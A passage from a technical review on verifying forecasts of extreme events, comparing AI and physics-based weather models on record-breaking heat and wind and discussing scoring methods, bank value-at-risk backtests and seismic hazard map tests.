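All the ensembles missed far more records when checked against station observations than against HRES-fc0. At stations, 50–52% of records were above every member of the AI ensembles, and 62–63% were above every member of the IFS. With HRES-fc0 as the reference, the shares were 9–21% for the AI ensembles and 39–45% for the IFS.

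The stations are not fully independent of ERA5 and HRES-fc0, because both use their measurements. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) lists other drawbacks, including measurement errors, uneven coverage and sudden changes in a station's data. For example, a station that moves from a shaded garden to an airfield could start breaking records without any change in the weather.

AI models don't always do better in station checks either. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared wind forecasts from the IFS with those from ECMWF's AI ensemble at 9,246 stations between July and November 2025. The raw IFS forecasts were substantially better at every lead time from one to 15 days. Post-processing removed much of the difference, and the remaining difference was mostly significant at short lead times. The IFS has a grid of about 9 km and the AI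 ensemble one of about 30 km, so the nearest IFS grid point may represent the station better. The comparison covers all winds, so it provides little evidence about extreme ones.

### A point and a grid cell

Much of the difference between a station measurement and a forecast comes from comparing a single point with a grid-cell average, not from an error in either. Ben Bouallègue (2020) considers this mismatch, called representativeness error, the main source of observation uncertainty for weather near the ground.

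Ben Bouallègue, in *Accounting for representativeness in the verification of ensemble forecasts*, estimated how much single stations differ from the average over a larger area. He used a normal distribution for temperature, one cut off at zero for wind, and a skewed distribution for rain that allows for dry stations. Random differences of this kind can then be added to the ensemble members before scoring. If all 50 members forecast an average of 5 mm over a grid cell, the adjusted ensemble might include some values of 0 mm and a few above 20 mm, because a gauge there could measure either.

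The adjustment makes sense for judging a weather model, which shouldn't be penalized for failing to forecast differences within one of its grid cells. But a farmer who uses the raw forecast for a single field still faces the full error. For that user, the unadjusted comparison with a gauge is the relevant one, and the forecaster should apply the adjustment as post-processing before issuing the probability.

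Representativeness does not explain all the unreliability found when forecasts are checked against station observations. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) compared ECMWF's raw ensemble in West Africa with satellite rainfall averaged over boxes of 5° by 2°, which largely avoids the problem. The one-day probabilities of rain were still unreliable. They became reliable only for five-day totals over large areas, when some rain was almost certain anyway.

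### Scores that allow for observation error

*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) showed that with noisy observations, an ordinary proper score favors forecasts of the measurement over forecasts of the truth. Suppose heavy rain has a true chance of 10%, and a gauge misses 20% of heavy rain and wrongly reports it on 5% of other days. The gauge then records heavy rain 12.5% of the time. A forecast of 12.5% gets an expected Brier score of 0.1094, slightly better than the 0.1100 for the correct forecast of 10%. If both were checked against the truth, the correct forecast would score better, at 0.0900 compared with 0.0906.

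Ferro's correction changes the score for each recorded outcome so that it has the right average. Let r₀ be the chance that the data show an event when none happened, and r₁ the chance that they miss a real one. For a forecast probability f, the corrected Brier score is

- [(1 − r₀)(1 − f)² − r₁f²] / (1 − r₀ − r₁) if the data show an event
- [(1 − r₁)f² − r₀(1 − f)²] / (1 − r₀ − r₁) if they do not.

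With r₀ = 0.05 and r₁ = 0.2, a forecast of 10% scores 1.023 when the gauge records heavy rain and −0.043 when it doesn't, so a single score can be negative. The average over many such days is 0.125 × 1.023 − 0.875 × 0.043 = 0.090, the same as the average from scoring against the truth.

The method needs the two error rates, and it assumes that the errors are independent of the forecast, given whether the event really occurred. This is doubtful when a threshold defines the event. If the true temperature is 0.1 °C below the record, a small error can create a false record, and a good forecast will also have given a high probability on that day. When 1 − r₀ − r₁ is close to zero, the data hardly distinguish events from non-events, and dividing by such a small number makes the corrected score unreliable.

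Wessel and colleagues therefore used a later version, from *Uncertainties in the observational reference* (Ramon, Lledó and colleagues, 2023), in which the error rates depend on the forecast probability. This version gives the right average but is no longer proper, so a forecaster could in principle gain by misstating a probability. Since nobody knows the true temperatures, they treated ERA5 as the truth and HRES-fc0 as the noisy data, then did the reverse. The AI ensembles beat the IFS in both cases.

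This is weaker support than it seems. When ERA5 is taken as the truth, the forecasts can be scored against it directly, so the right answer is already known. That direct comparison favoured the IFS at the highest thresholds, while the corrected score favoured the AI ensembles. The two may disagree because Wessel and colleagues estimated the error rates in ten equal ranges of forecast probability. For records, nearly all forecasts fall between 0% and 10%, and within that range the method again assumes that the errors don't depend on the forecast. The station results are better evidence for the AI ensembles.

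### Why the IFS seems to make opposite errors

The IFS gave too little probability to heat records in one study and about eight times too much to heat far beyond the record in the other. The difference in reference data seems to be the obvious cause, and we can test this roughly with the published counts. Changing the reference data doesn't change the forecast probabilities, so the occurrence ratio changes in proportion to the number of observed exceedances.

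| Grid | Threshold | Ratio with HRES-fc0 | Ratio with ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25° | 90th percentile | 1.14 | about 1.3 |
| 0.25° | Record | 1.48 | about 1.2 |
| 1.5° | Record + 2 units | about 0.09 | 0.12 |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from counts. They are approximate because the counts don't weight grid cells by area, and those for the 0.25° grid are not specific to three-day forecasts. On the 0.25° grid, the ratio rises as events approach the record when HRES-fc0 is the reference, but falls when ERA5 is. It stays above 1 with both references, and the large excess on the 1.5° grid is slightly larger with HRES-fc0, so the choice of reference alone can't explain the conflict.

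Changing the grid can reverse which dataset has more heat records. HRES-fc0 had 28% more than ERA5 on the 0.25° grid but 31% fewer on the 1.5° grid (3,514 against ERA5's 5,129). This is probably because averaging over larger cells removes local differences in mountains and along coasts but leaves HRES-fc0 cooler over tropical land. *Uncertainty propagation in observational references to climate model scales*, by Bellprat, Massonnet and colleagues, shows that averaging reduces errors less when they extend over larger areas and longer periods. For sea temperatures averaged over a month and a large part of the Pacific, an uncertainty of 0.22 °C at each point falls to 0.007 °C if errors extend over about 100 km and one day, but only to 0.076 °C if they extend over 1,000 km and ten days. Averaging would not reduce an error shared by the whole region.

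On the coarse grid, a single IFS run from 2020 forecast 5,489 heat records over land two days ahead, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. ERA5 had 7,754 records and HRES-fc0 had 4,102, so the run forecast too few compared with ERA5 and too many compared with HRES-fc0. Changing the reference therefore shifts the result in the opposite direction from the one needed to explain the conflict.

The time of day may also matter. Wessel and colleagues' records include warm nights, while Van Velthoven and colleagues used the highest value at either 00 or 12 UTC, which mostly selects daytime heat. The IFS was much better calibrated by day than by night, so some of its shortfall in Wessel and colleagues' study may come from night-time forecasts, which Van Velthoven and colleagues hardly tested.

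The remaining difference is how extreme the threshold is, which probably accounts for much of the gap. On the same 1.5° grid and with ERA5 as the reference, Wang and colleagues found a ratio of 0.92 for the raw IFS at the record. They used records of daily maximum temperature and forecasts up to seven days ahead, so the comparison is imperfect, but the drop from 0.92 to 0.12 is large.

One ensemble can have both errors if it is too narrow in most places and too warm in a few. In this invented example, every place has a true chance of 0.1% of setting a record and 0.0005% of exceeding a much higher threshold.

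| | Cases | Records forecast | Higher exceedances forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places where the ensemble is too narrow | 1,000,000 | 700 | 2 |
| Places where it is too warm | 10,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Total forecast | 1,010,000 | 800 | 42 |
| Actually expected | 1,010,000 | 1,010 | 5 |
| Occurrence ratio | | 1.26 | 0.12 |

The warm places make up only 1% of the cases and barely affect the result when the threshold is the record. At the higher threshold, real events are so rare that these places account for almost all of the forecast probability.

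Van Velthoven and colleagues suspect a mismatch of this kind, because the thresholds come from ERA5's climate and the IFS has its own. It matters most where temperatures vary little from year to year, because a small offset there amounts to many units. Over tropical oceans, the monthly maxima in HRES-fc0 are about one unit warmer than those in ERA5.

Over tropical land, however, they are about one unit cooler, and the study tested only land. HRES-fc0 passed the highest threshold there 21 times and ERA5 passed it 28 times, compared with about 233 expected from the IFS forecasts, so a difference between the two reference datasets can't account for the excess. To produce that excess, the IFS forecasts would have to become too warm within two days of starting, at least in some places or some members. Mapping the 233 expected exceedances would test this. Scoring the same forecasts on both grids,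 with the same hours and thresholds, would separate the other causes.

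## Single forecasts and events selected after they happened

Many weather models give one forecast instead of an ensemble. These include ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based run (HRES) and the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and Aurora. The exceedance probability from such a forecast is always 0% or 100%.

Suppose such a model forecasts an exceedance on 10 of 1,000 days. Four of these warnings are right, and six other exceedances come without warning. The reliability diagram then has only two points, an observed frequency of 40% where the forecast was 100% and 0.6% where it was 0%. An ensemble with the same information could have forecast 40% and 0.6% instead of 100% and 0%, and been perfectly calibrated. The single forecast looks overconfident because it can only give probabilities of 0% or 100%, so comparing the two diagrams wouldn't show which model is better.

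The occurrence ratio can still be calculated, but here it is 10/10 = 1 and doesn't show that most of the warnings came on the wrong days. For a fuller comparison, one can use past errors to turn the single forecast into probabilities, or turn the ensemble into a yes-or-no forecast by counting any probability above a chosen cut-off as a warning. A low cut-off catches more events but causes more false alarms, and the best choice depends on the user's costs.

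### Why hit rates fall as events get rarer

Scores for yes-or-no forecasts include the hit rate, which is the share of events that the model forecast, and the threat score, which is hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) showed in *The extreme dependency score* that these and several similar scores tend to zero as events become rarer, for practically any real forecasting system.

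To see why, suppose the temperature's difference from its average is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A perfect physics-based run gets the predictable part right and adds its own random value for the unpredictable part, unrelated to the real value.

| Base rate | Hit rate of the perfect run | Hit rate of random warnings | Threat score of the perfect run |
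|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 10% | 0.19 |
| 1% | 13% | 1% | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 0.01% | 0.01 |

The model is the same in every row, and its advantage over random warnings grows as the event gets rarer, from 3 times as many hits to about 230 times as many. A low hit rate for a rare event therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is bad at extremes. The share of correct forecasts is no better as a measure, because it approaches 100% for rarer events even when warnings are random.

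Stephenson and colleagues describe the decline by assuming that the hit rate is roughly proportional to the base rate raised to some power. They tested this on 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. The power was about 0.21 for the Met Office model and 0.48 for a simple rule that the last six hours' rain would repeat. It is 1 for random warnings. So each time the event becomes ten times rarer, the hit rate falls by about 38% for the model, 67% for the simple rule and 90% for random warnings.

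Their extreme dependency score measures this rate of decline. It is 2 log(p)/log(h) − 1, where p is the base rate and h is the share of all cases that are hits. The score is 0 for random warnings and 1 for perfect ones. At Eskdalemuir it settled at about 0.65 for the model and 0.35 for the simple rule, even at high thresholds. But the score ignores false alarms, so someone who warns every day also gets 1. Stephenson and colleagues therefore recommend reporting it with the number of warnings, and say that forecasts of rare events should ideally be probabilities.

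### The forecaster's dilemma

People often look up a forecast only after something extreme has happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone predicted the demand. Checking forecasts only after such events makes good forecasts look too mild and rewards exaggeration. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015).

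In the temperature example, the single forecast that minimizes squared error is the predictable part alone. It is right on average over all days. But if the temperature turns out to be 4 °C above normal, the predictable and unpredictable parts probably contributed 2 °C each, since both vary equally. This forecast therefore falls short, on average, by half the observed departure from normal. The table compares it with an exaggerated forecast that adds 2 °C every day. The typical error is the root mean squared error.

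| Days selected | Average outcome | Average ideal forecast | Typical error, ideal | Typical error, exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 °C | 0 °C | 1.00 °C | 2.24 °C |
| Hottest 10% | 2.48 °C | 1.24 °C | 1.46 °C | 1.08 °C |
| Hottest 1% | 3.77 °C | 1.88 °C | 2.02 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Hottest 0.1% | 4.76 °C | 2.38 °C | 2.49 °C | 0.82 °C |

The exaggerated forecast is useless on ordinary days but looks much better on the hottest ones. The ideal forecast's error grows steadily and without limit as the selected days get hotter.

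Selecting days by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem. On days when the ideal forecast is 2 °C, the temperature averages 2 °C. On days when the exaggerated forecast is 4 °C, the temperature also averages 2 °C, which shows that the forecast is exaggerated.

Probability forecasts have the same problem. If they are scored only on days when an extreme occurred, the best strategy is to give the extreme a probability of 100% every day. Lerch and colleagues simulated a forecaster who knows the right distribution and another who shifts it upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the shifted forecast had the better CRPS, 0.79 against 0.96. On the threshold-weighted CRPS, which includes every case, the right forecast did better, with 0.018 against 0.575.

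The dilemma matters less when the weather is highly predictable. In the same simulations, the right forecast scored best even on the selected cases once the unpredictable part of the weather was small enough.

### The case for the physics-based run

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of single forecasts on record-breaking events. It defines a record for each land grid cell and calendar month from ERA5 data for 1979–2017, roughly the AI models' training period. In 2020, ERA5 had 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. Many of these cases belong to the same weather events, but they cover far more situations than a few case studies could.

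Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days of the forecast. The results for 2018 were similar, even though the Pacific was in a different phase of the El Niño cycle.

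The AI models forecast too few records and usually underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record. The error of HRES grew much less with that margin, and hardly at all for cold records.

Zhang and colleagues explain this as a failure to extrapolate. An AI model is trained on past weather and may predict poorly when values fall outside that range, while the equations in a physics-based model apply equally to record-breaking weather. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares the limit to an "implicit ceiling". Engelke, another member of the team, concludes in a KIT press release (2026) that physics-based models remain indispensable for the most extreme events.

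Zhang and colleagues also discuss the forecaster's dilemma and add two checks that are less affected by it. In one, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down in small steps and recorded how many records it predicted and how many of its warnings were false. HRES had the better trade-off between the two for heat, cold and wind at all lead times. This check provides their strongest evidence because it counts false alarms and accounts for forecasts that are too mild.

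For the other check, they selected cases in which HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted to ECMWF's operational data both forecast a record. HRES again had smaller errors. They also compared HRES with adapted versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather using the same reference data, HRES-fc0, and HRES still performed better on the observed records.

HRES had a disadvantage in the main test because the AI forecasts started from ERA5, which uses observations from up to nine hours after the start time, while HRES used only three hours of later observations. However, the test checked HRES against HRES-fc0 and the AI models against ERA5, and the ranking for temperature can reverse when the reference changes.

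### An average and a single run

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reply that the test compares two different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to forecast the average of all possible outcomes, whereas HRES calculates one possible outcome. If the existing record is 40 °C, and 36 °C and 42 °C are equally likely, a model that correctly forecasts the average of 39 °C will miss the new record if the temperature reaches 42 °C.

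This explains why AI models forecast too few records. In the temperature example, the real temperature and a perfect physics-based run both exceed the 1% threshold 1% of the time. The ideal average forecast exceeds it only about 0.05% of the time, so its occurrence ratio is 20.

But it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on records. The perfect run in the example also falls short by half the outcome on average, because its random part is unrelated to the real one. On the hottest 1% of days, its typical error is 2.26 °C, compared with 2.02 °C for the average forecast. To have a smaller error than the average forecast on such days, a physics-based run must either exaggerate or depart from that forecast in ways that contain real information about the outcome.

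One of Wessel, Spuler and colleagues' own results supports this. When heat records occurred in 2022, HRES was above the IFS ensemble's mean in more than 80% of cases. They take this as a sign that a single run isn't pulled towards the average. But in a perfect ensemble, a single run would be above the mean only about half the time, even on record days. HRES probably had an additional advantage or a warm bias, perhaps because of its finer grid, which the reference data also use.

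The growth of the AI errors doesn't by itself show that the models hit a ceiling and fail to extrapolate. In a supplement to *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that even an ideal average forecast always falls short, on average, when one selects only outcomes above a threshold. For any given state of knowledge, raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. However, selection alone cannot explain why HRES did better on the same type of events.

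### Recalibrating every model in the same way

A forecast can be too mild and still contain useful information. Suppose a model never forecasts more than 38 °C at a place where the record is 40 °C, but 30% of its 38 °C forecasts are followed by a new record. Someone who knows this can read a 38 °C forecast as a 30% chance of a new record.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues applied this idea to HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They converted each single forecast into a full distribution, separately for every place, variable and lead time. Like CORP, their method merges cases wherever a higher forecast would imply a lower chance of exceeding a threshold, but it covers all thresholds together. They then calculated the threshold-weighted CRPS of the converted forecasts, which they call the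 threshold-weighted potential CRPS because it measures how good the forecasts could be after correction.

The evaluation covered 702 start times in 2020 on a 1.5-degree grid, with ERA5 as the reference for all models. For monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time for temperature, wind, air pressure and rain. At the local 99th percentile, FuXi had the best score in 28% of comparisons across places, variables and lead times, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%. For wind, no model was best across most of the map.

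These results show that the AI forecasts contain at least as much information about records as HRES does. They don't show that a forecaster could have used that information in time, because the conversion was fitted to the same 702 forecasts it was tested on. There were 28,490 cases of record heat at 29,040 grid points, an average of about one per point, but about two thirds of the points had none. At many points, the conversion was therefore fitted to the only record of the year and then tested on that same record.

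As a check, Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to data from 2018–2019 and tested it on data from 2020 for Pangu-Weather and HRES. The ranking stayed mostly the same at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the corrected forecasts generally fell further short of their potential at more extreme thresholds. This is unsurprising because a place's archive contains no values beyond its own record. A usable correction for records would probably have to pool data from many places.

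### How the score decides the winner

Zhang also co-wrote a later study that tested these explanations, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026). It compares HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora on records in 2022. All four models started from the same ECMWF data and were checked against the same reference. The table combines forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

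| Model | Heat records missed | False heat warnings | Occurrence ratio, heat | Wind records missed | False wind warnings | Occurrence ratio, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 0.66 | 62% | 62% | 1.01 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 1.67 | 91% | 68% | 3.65 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 2.63 | 90% | 36% | 6.54 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 2.73 | 96% | 76% | 5.59 |

For every 100 heat records, HRES predicted 53 and gave 99 false alarms, while Aurora predicted 27 and gave 11. If the forecasts are used without adjustment, HRES is more useful when missing a record is much worse than a false alarm, and Aurora is more useful when false alarms do a lot of harm.

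The scores also weight these errors differently. When Biegert and colleagues looked only at observed records, HRES generally did best for heat, cold and wind, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. With the potential CRPS, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently best at longer ones. With a squared error weighted towards values above the record, HRES was the worst model at longer lead times.

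That last score favours cautious forecasts. If the record is 40 °C, forecasting 39 °C when 41 °C occurs gets a penalty of 1, while forecasting 41 °C when 39 °C occurs gets a penalty of 3. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's total penalty for heat. The penalties are unequal because the score is designed to reward forecasts of the average. They don't reflect the harm either mistake causes, so this result doesn't establish that AI forecasts are better in general.

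Biegert and colleagues then split the score into discrimination and miscalibration, much as Murphy split the Brier score. The models had similar discrimination, except for Pangu-Weather, which had the least. Most of the difference in their rankings came from miscalibration.

Here, however, calibration means the average outcome equals the forecast. Even the perfect physics-based run in the temperature example would fail this test. When it forecasts 4 °C above normal, the temperature averages only 2 °C above normal, because half of the forecast departure usually comes from the run's own random part. HRES's miscalibration therefore comes partly from giving one possible outcome instead of an average, and need not reflect a fault in its physics.

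### What remains of the finding, especially for wind

The finding that single AI forecasts, taken at face value, predict too few records has held up well. Someone who warns only when GraphCast or Aurora forecasts a record will miss most records. But for temperature, the claim that HRES is more accurate is less secure, because the result depends on which reference data and score are used.

The original result is stronger for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a 1.5-degree grid, using either ERA5 or HRES-fc0 to select records and either one to measure errors. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records in all four combinations when forecasting two days ahead. Its typical error was 1.35 m/s with ERA5 for both purposes, against 1.50–1.60 m/s for the AI models. With HRES-fc0 for both, it was 1.01 m/s, against 1.48–1.60 m/s.

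The October study's wind results also favor HRES, which caught about four times as many wind records as GraphCast and had a larger share of correct warnings. This advantage is harder to attribute to exaggerated forecasts, because HRES forecast almost exactly as many wind records as occurred. The reference data came from ECMWF's own system, which may have helped HRES somewhat.

But the advantage disappears under other tests. When Van Velthoven and colleagues selected cases in which both HRES and an AI model forecast a wind record, each AI model had smaller errors than HRES with ERA5 as the reference, but results were mixed with HRES-fc0. GraphCast also had a better potential CRPS for wind records in the June study, while in the October study the differences between models shrank at longer lead times. Much of the AI models' problem with wind therefore seems to be that they forecast winds that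 are too weak, which a correction could partly fix.

It is unclear whether they also fail to extrapolate. FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records at a lead time of two days but only 38 at ten days, while ERA5 had 2,676. Averaging over a range of possible outcomes that grows with lead time would produce this fall, but a fixed ceiling would not. GraphCast's count also fell, though Pangu-Weather's rose slightly. However, Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at short lead times, when there is less uncertainty to average over, so averaging may not be the whole explanation.

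Evidence from individual events is mixed too. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which the AI model FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. They also note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. An event that sets a local record may therefore still resemble others in a model's global training data.

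AI ensembles avoid the averaging problem because they forecast a range of outcomes, but they learn from much the same historical data. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues accept that their good results for record heat don't rule out a limit on extrapolation. They suggest retraining the models on data without extreme events and testing whether the models can still forecast such events.

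## Long records of floods, storms, earthquakes and bank losses

Engineers choose the height of a dike or the strength of a building based on the chance of an extreme over decades, not on tomorrow's forecast. A hydrologist might estimate a river's 100-year flow at 300 m³/s, meaning that each year has a 1% chance of a higher flow. To check this estimate, the hydrologist counts the years when the flow exceeded 300 m³/s. Because the estimated probability is the same every year, the check needs only one occurrence ratio.

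One site provides very little evidence. If the estimated yearly chance of 1% is right and the years are independent, the chance of no exceedance in 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. The chance of exactly one is 31%, and the chance of two or more is 9%. If the true yearly chance is 2%, the chance of no exceedance is still 36%. At the usual 5% significance level, 50 years without an exceedance rule out only yearly chances above 5.8%, which is the yearly chance of exceeding a 17-year level.

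Pooling sites gives more events. With 100 independent sites, 50 years of data should contain about 50 exceedances of the 100-year level, with a standard deviation of 7. Cito, Vitale and Iervolino (2024) point out in *Territorial exceedance of probabilistic seismic hazard from ShakeMap data* that the expected number is the same even if the sites are dependent, because it is always the sum of the expected numbers at each site. But the actual number varies more when sites flood together. Pooled sites also share the same 50 years, so if unusually few large storms crossed the region in that period, adding more sites there won't reveal it.

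### Daily loss limits at banks

Banks can check their models faster because they make a new forecast every trading day. A bank uses its model to estimate its value at risk, here the loss that it should have a 1% chance of exceeding the next day. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank supervision, the bank counts how often its losses exceeded this value over 250 trading days. A correct model has 2.5 exceedances on average. Up to four have no consequences, five to nine increase the capital the bank must hold, and ten or more lead supervisors to presume that the model is faulty.

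The economist Paul Kupiec proposed a test in 1995 that can also reject a model for having too few exceedances. For x exceedances in n days and a stated probability p, it calculates

LR = 2 × [x ln(x/(np)) + (n − x) ln((n − x)/(n(1 − p)))].

The result is zero if the observed frequency equals p and grows as the frequency gets further from p. The test rejects the model at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84. With 250 days and a stated probability of 1%, a model passes if it has one to six exceedances. The table shows how often models would pass each test if the days were independent.

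| True chance of exceeding the limit | Passes Basel test (0–4 exceedances) | Passes Kupiec's test (1–6 exceedances) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 71% |
| 1% (correct) | 89% | 91% |
| 2% | 44% | 76% |
| 3% | 13% | 37% |

A model with a true exceedance rate of 2%, twice the stated rate, therefore has a 44% chance of passing the Basel test. It is even more likely to pass Kupiec's test, which allows two more exceedances. With 1,000 days of data, Kupiec's test accepts 5 to 16 exceedances, and the same model passes only 22% of the time.

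Banks have often overstated their risk in calm markets. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks. They found two exceedances where 74 would be expected, an occurrence ratio of 0.03. The Basel test does not penalize this because it only penalizes too many exceedances.

The days are not independent either. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, found that the limits of six large American banks were generally cautious, but that exceedances tended to cluster and could be large. James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń later found that large American banks' limits were also cautious before the 2008 financial crisis, but were exceeded too often during it, again in clusters. A bank's model can therefore pass for years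 and then fail when markets become turbulent. The count over the whole period can even look right if too few exceedances in quiet years offset too many in a crisis.

### Earthquake maps against centuries of shaking

A seismic hazard map shows the strength of ground shaking that corresponds to a chosen return period at each place. Seismologists calculate it from how often earthquakes of each size occur nearby and how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance. If exceedances occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in t years is

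p = 1 − e^(−t/T),

where T is the return period. The 475-year level, which many building codes use, has a 10% chance of at least one exceedance in 50 years. The same p is the expected share of sites on the map where shaking exceeds the mapped level at least once.

Instrumental earthquake records go back only to about 1900. Longer tests use seismic intensity, which rates shaking by what people felt and what was damaged, so experts can estimate it from historical reports. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) brings together tests from five countries. The last column below is the observed share of sites divided by the expected share.

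| Region | Return period of map (years) | Length of record (years) | Expected share of sites | Observed share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 475 | 162 | 28.9% | 6.4% | 0.22 |
| Japan | 475 | 510 | 66.0% | 27.0% | 0.41 |
| Nepal | 475 | 379 | 55.0% | 7.3% | 0.13 |
| France | 475 | 507 | 65.6% | 34.0% | 0.52 |
| California | 2,475 | 162 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.10 |
| Japan | 2,475 | 510 | 19.0% | 12.5% | 0.66 |
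| Italy | 2,500 | 1,008 | 33.5% | 3.3% | 0.10 |

All the ratios are below 1, so the maps seem to overestimate the probability of strong shaking. But the maps show ground acceleration or velocity, which researchers must convert to intensity before comparing. The usual conversion equations work well for the typical shaking in an earthquake, but they give intensities that are too high when shaking is unusually strong for that earthquake. Such shaking contributes most to the levels on a hazard map.

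Correcting the conversion in California reduced the gap between the expected and observed shares by 40–70%. For the 475-year map, that reduction would raise the ratio from 0.22 to between 0.53 and 0.77. Allowing for small earthquakes missing from the historical record reduced the gap by only 10–15%, and accounting for local ground conditions tended to widen it. Hazard maps usually show the average of many alternative models, which a few high estimates can pull up. Using the median instead reduced the gap by only about 10–14%.

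Salditch and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a systematic fault in the hazard models. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their results, because they report the corrected comparison only for California, where part of the gap remained.

Cito and colleagues avoided the conversion by using maps of estimated ground motion for Italian earthquakes from 2008 to 2019. They compared three hazard models, each with three measures of shaking. Shaking should have exceeded the 50-year level in 21.3% of the territory, but it did so in only 3.4–6.3%. For the 475-year level, the expected share was 2.5% and the observed share was 0.3–0.9%.

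Part of this gap may come from the shaking maps, which give a middle estimate between measuring stations and can miss local peaks. Raising every estimate by one standard deviation increased the share at the 50-year level to 8–17%. The record is also short, with at most 19 earthquakes once aftershocks and other dependent events are removed. Cito and colleagues don't treat their comparison as a formal test, because that would require the full range of shares that each model allows. The comparison also can't show which hazard model is best. In central Italy, the models' accelerations differ by up to about 70%, yet all three models' values were exceeded over similar areas.

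A test in Romania had a better result. *Testing the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model (ESHM20) against observations from Romania* (Manea, Danciu and colleagues, 2025) used records of up to 322 years from 12 cities and found the number of exceedances consistent with the model. In Bucharest, shaking exceeded 0.1 g (a tenth of the acceleration of gravity) eight times and 0.2 g five times. The model gave a 34% chance of at least eight exceedances of 0.1 g and a 10% chance of at least five of 0.2 g. But eight of the 12 cities had only one exceedance of 0.2 g, and a single event is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Many of the exceedances also came from the same earthquakes in the Vrancea region, so the 12 cities are not independent tests.

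Most of these tests use earthquakes that seismologists already knew about when they made the maps. In *A comparison of USGS National Seismic Hazard Maps with observed ground motions*, Mak and Schorlemmer instead compared four generations of American maps with shaking since 2000, most of which came after the maps. For slow shaking in California, the forecasts appeared too high, but the newer maps agreed better with the observations.

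### The dispute over what one history can show

Critics have accused probabilistic seismic hazard maps of both understating and overstating the hazard. *NDSHA* (2017) objects that shaking in central Italy exceeded 0.35 g in 2009 and 0.4 g in 2016, above the official 475-year level of 0.25–0.275 g. It favours neo-deterministic maps, which estimate the strongest shaking from plausible earthquakes without necessarily attaching a probability. *A new probabilistic shift away from seismic hazard reality in Italy?* (2014) objects that probabilistic maps show severe shaking over 98–100% of Italy, while the historical record shows it over 42%.

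Even a correct map can seem too low or too high when the comparison doesn't test its stated probability. Over 12 years, shaking should exceed the 475-year level in about 2.5% of the territory. Someone who looks only at the area around a large earthquake will find the map too low, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. A 2,475-year map will seem too high when compared with a shorter record.

Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, measured how much chance can affect the match between a hazard map and observed shaking. They simulated 10,000 shaking histories for an imaginary region and compared them with a map calculated from the same assumptions, so the map was correct. In a region with few earthquakes, like north-western Europe, shaking should exceed the 500-year level at 10% of sites within 50 years.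 The share of sites averaged 10% over all histories but ranged from almost 0% to 90% in single histories.

Rare large earthquakes make the range this wide. In the quiet region, shaking from one earthquake of about magnitude 6 exceeds the 500-year level at 12% of sites on average, more than the share expected from all earthquakes in 50 years. In a region with 100 times as many earthquakes, similar to California, the mapped 500-year level is higher. The same earthquake exceeds it at only 0.24% of sites, and the total depends less on single events.

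Vanneste and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors into the maps. After 50 years in the quiet region, the check could not reliably detect a map that put shaking 93% too low or more than 200% too high. In the active region, it could miss maps that put shaking up to about 20% too low or 30% too high, and this range would have been wider if the simulations had included larger earthquakes. A 50-year test of a hazard map is therefore close to useless in a quiet region of this size, but can be informative in an active one.

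These results also make the pattern across countries harder to attribute to luck. In the simulations, the share of sites is about equally likely to fall above or below the expected value, so if the five countries in the study by Salditch and colleagues were independent tests of correct maps, all five would fall below it only about 3% of the time. A common cause, such as the conversion to intensity, is a more likely explanation.

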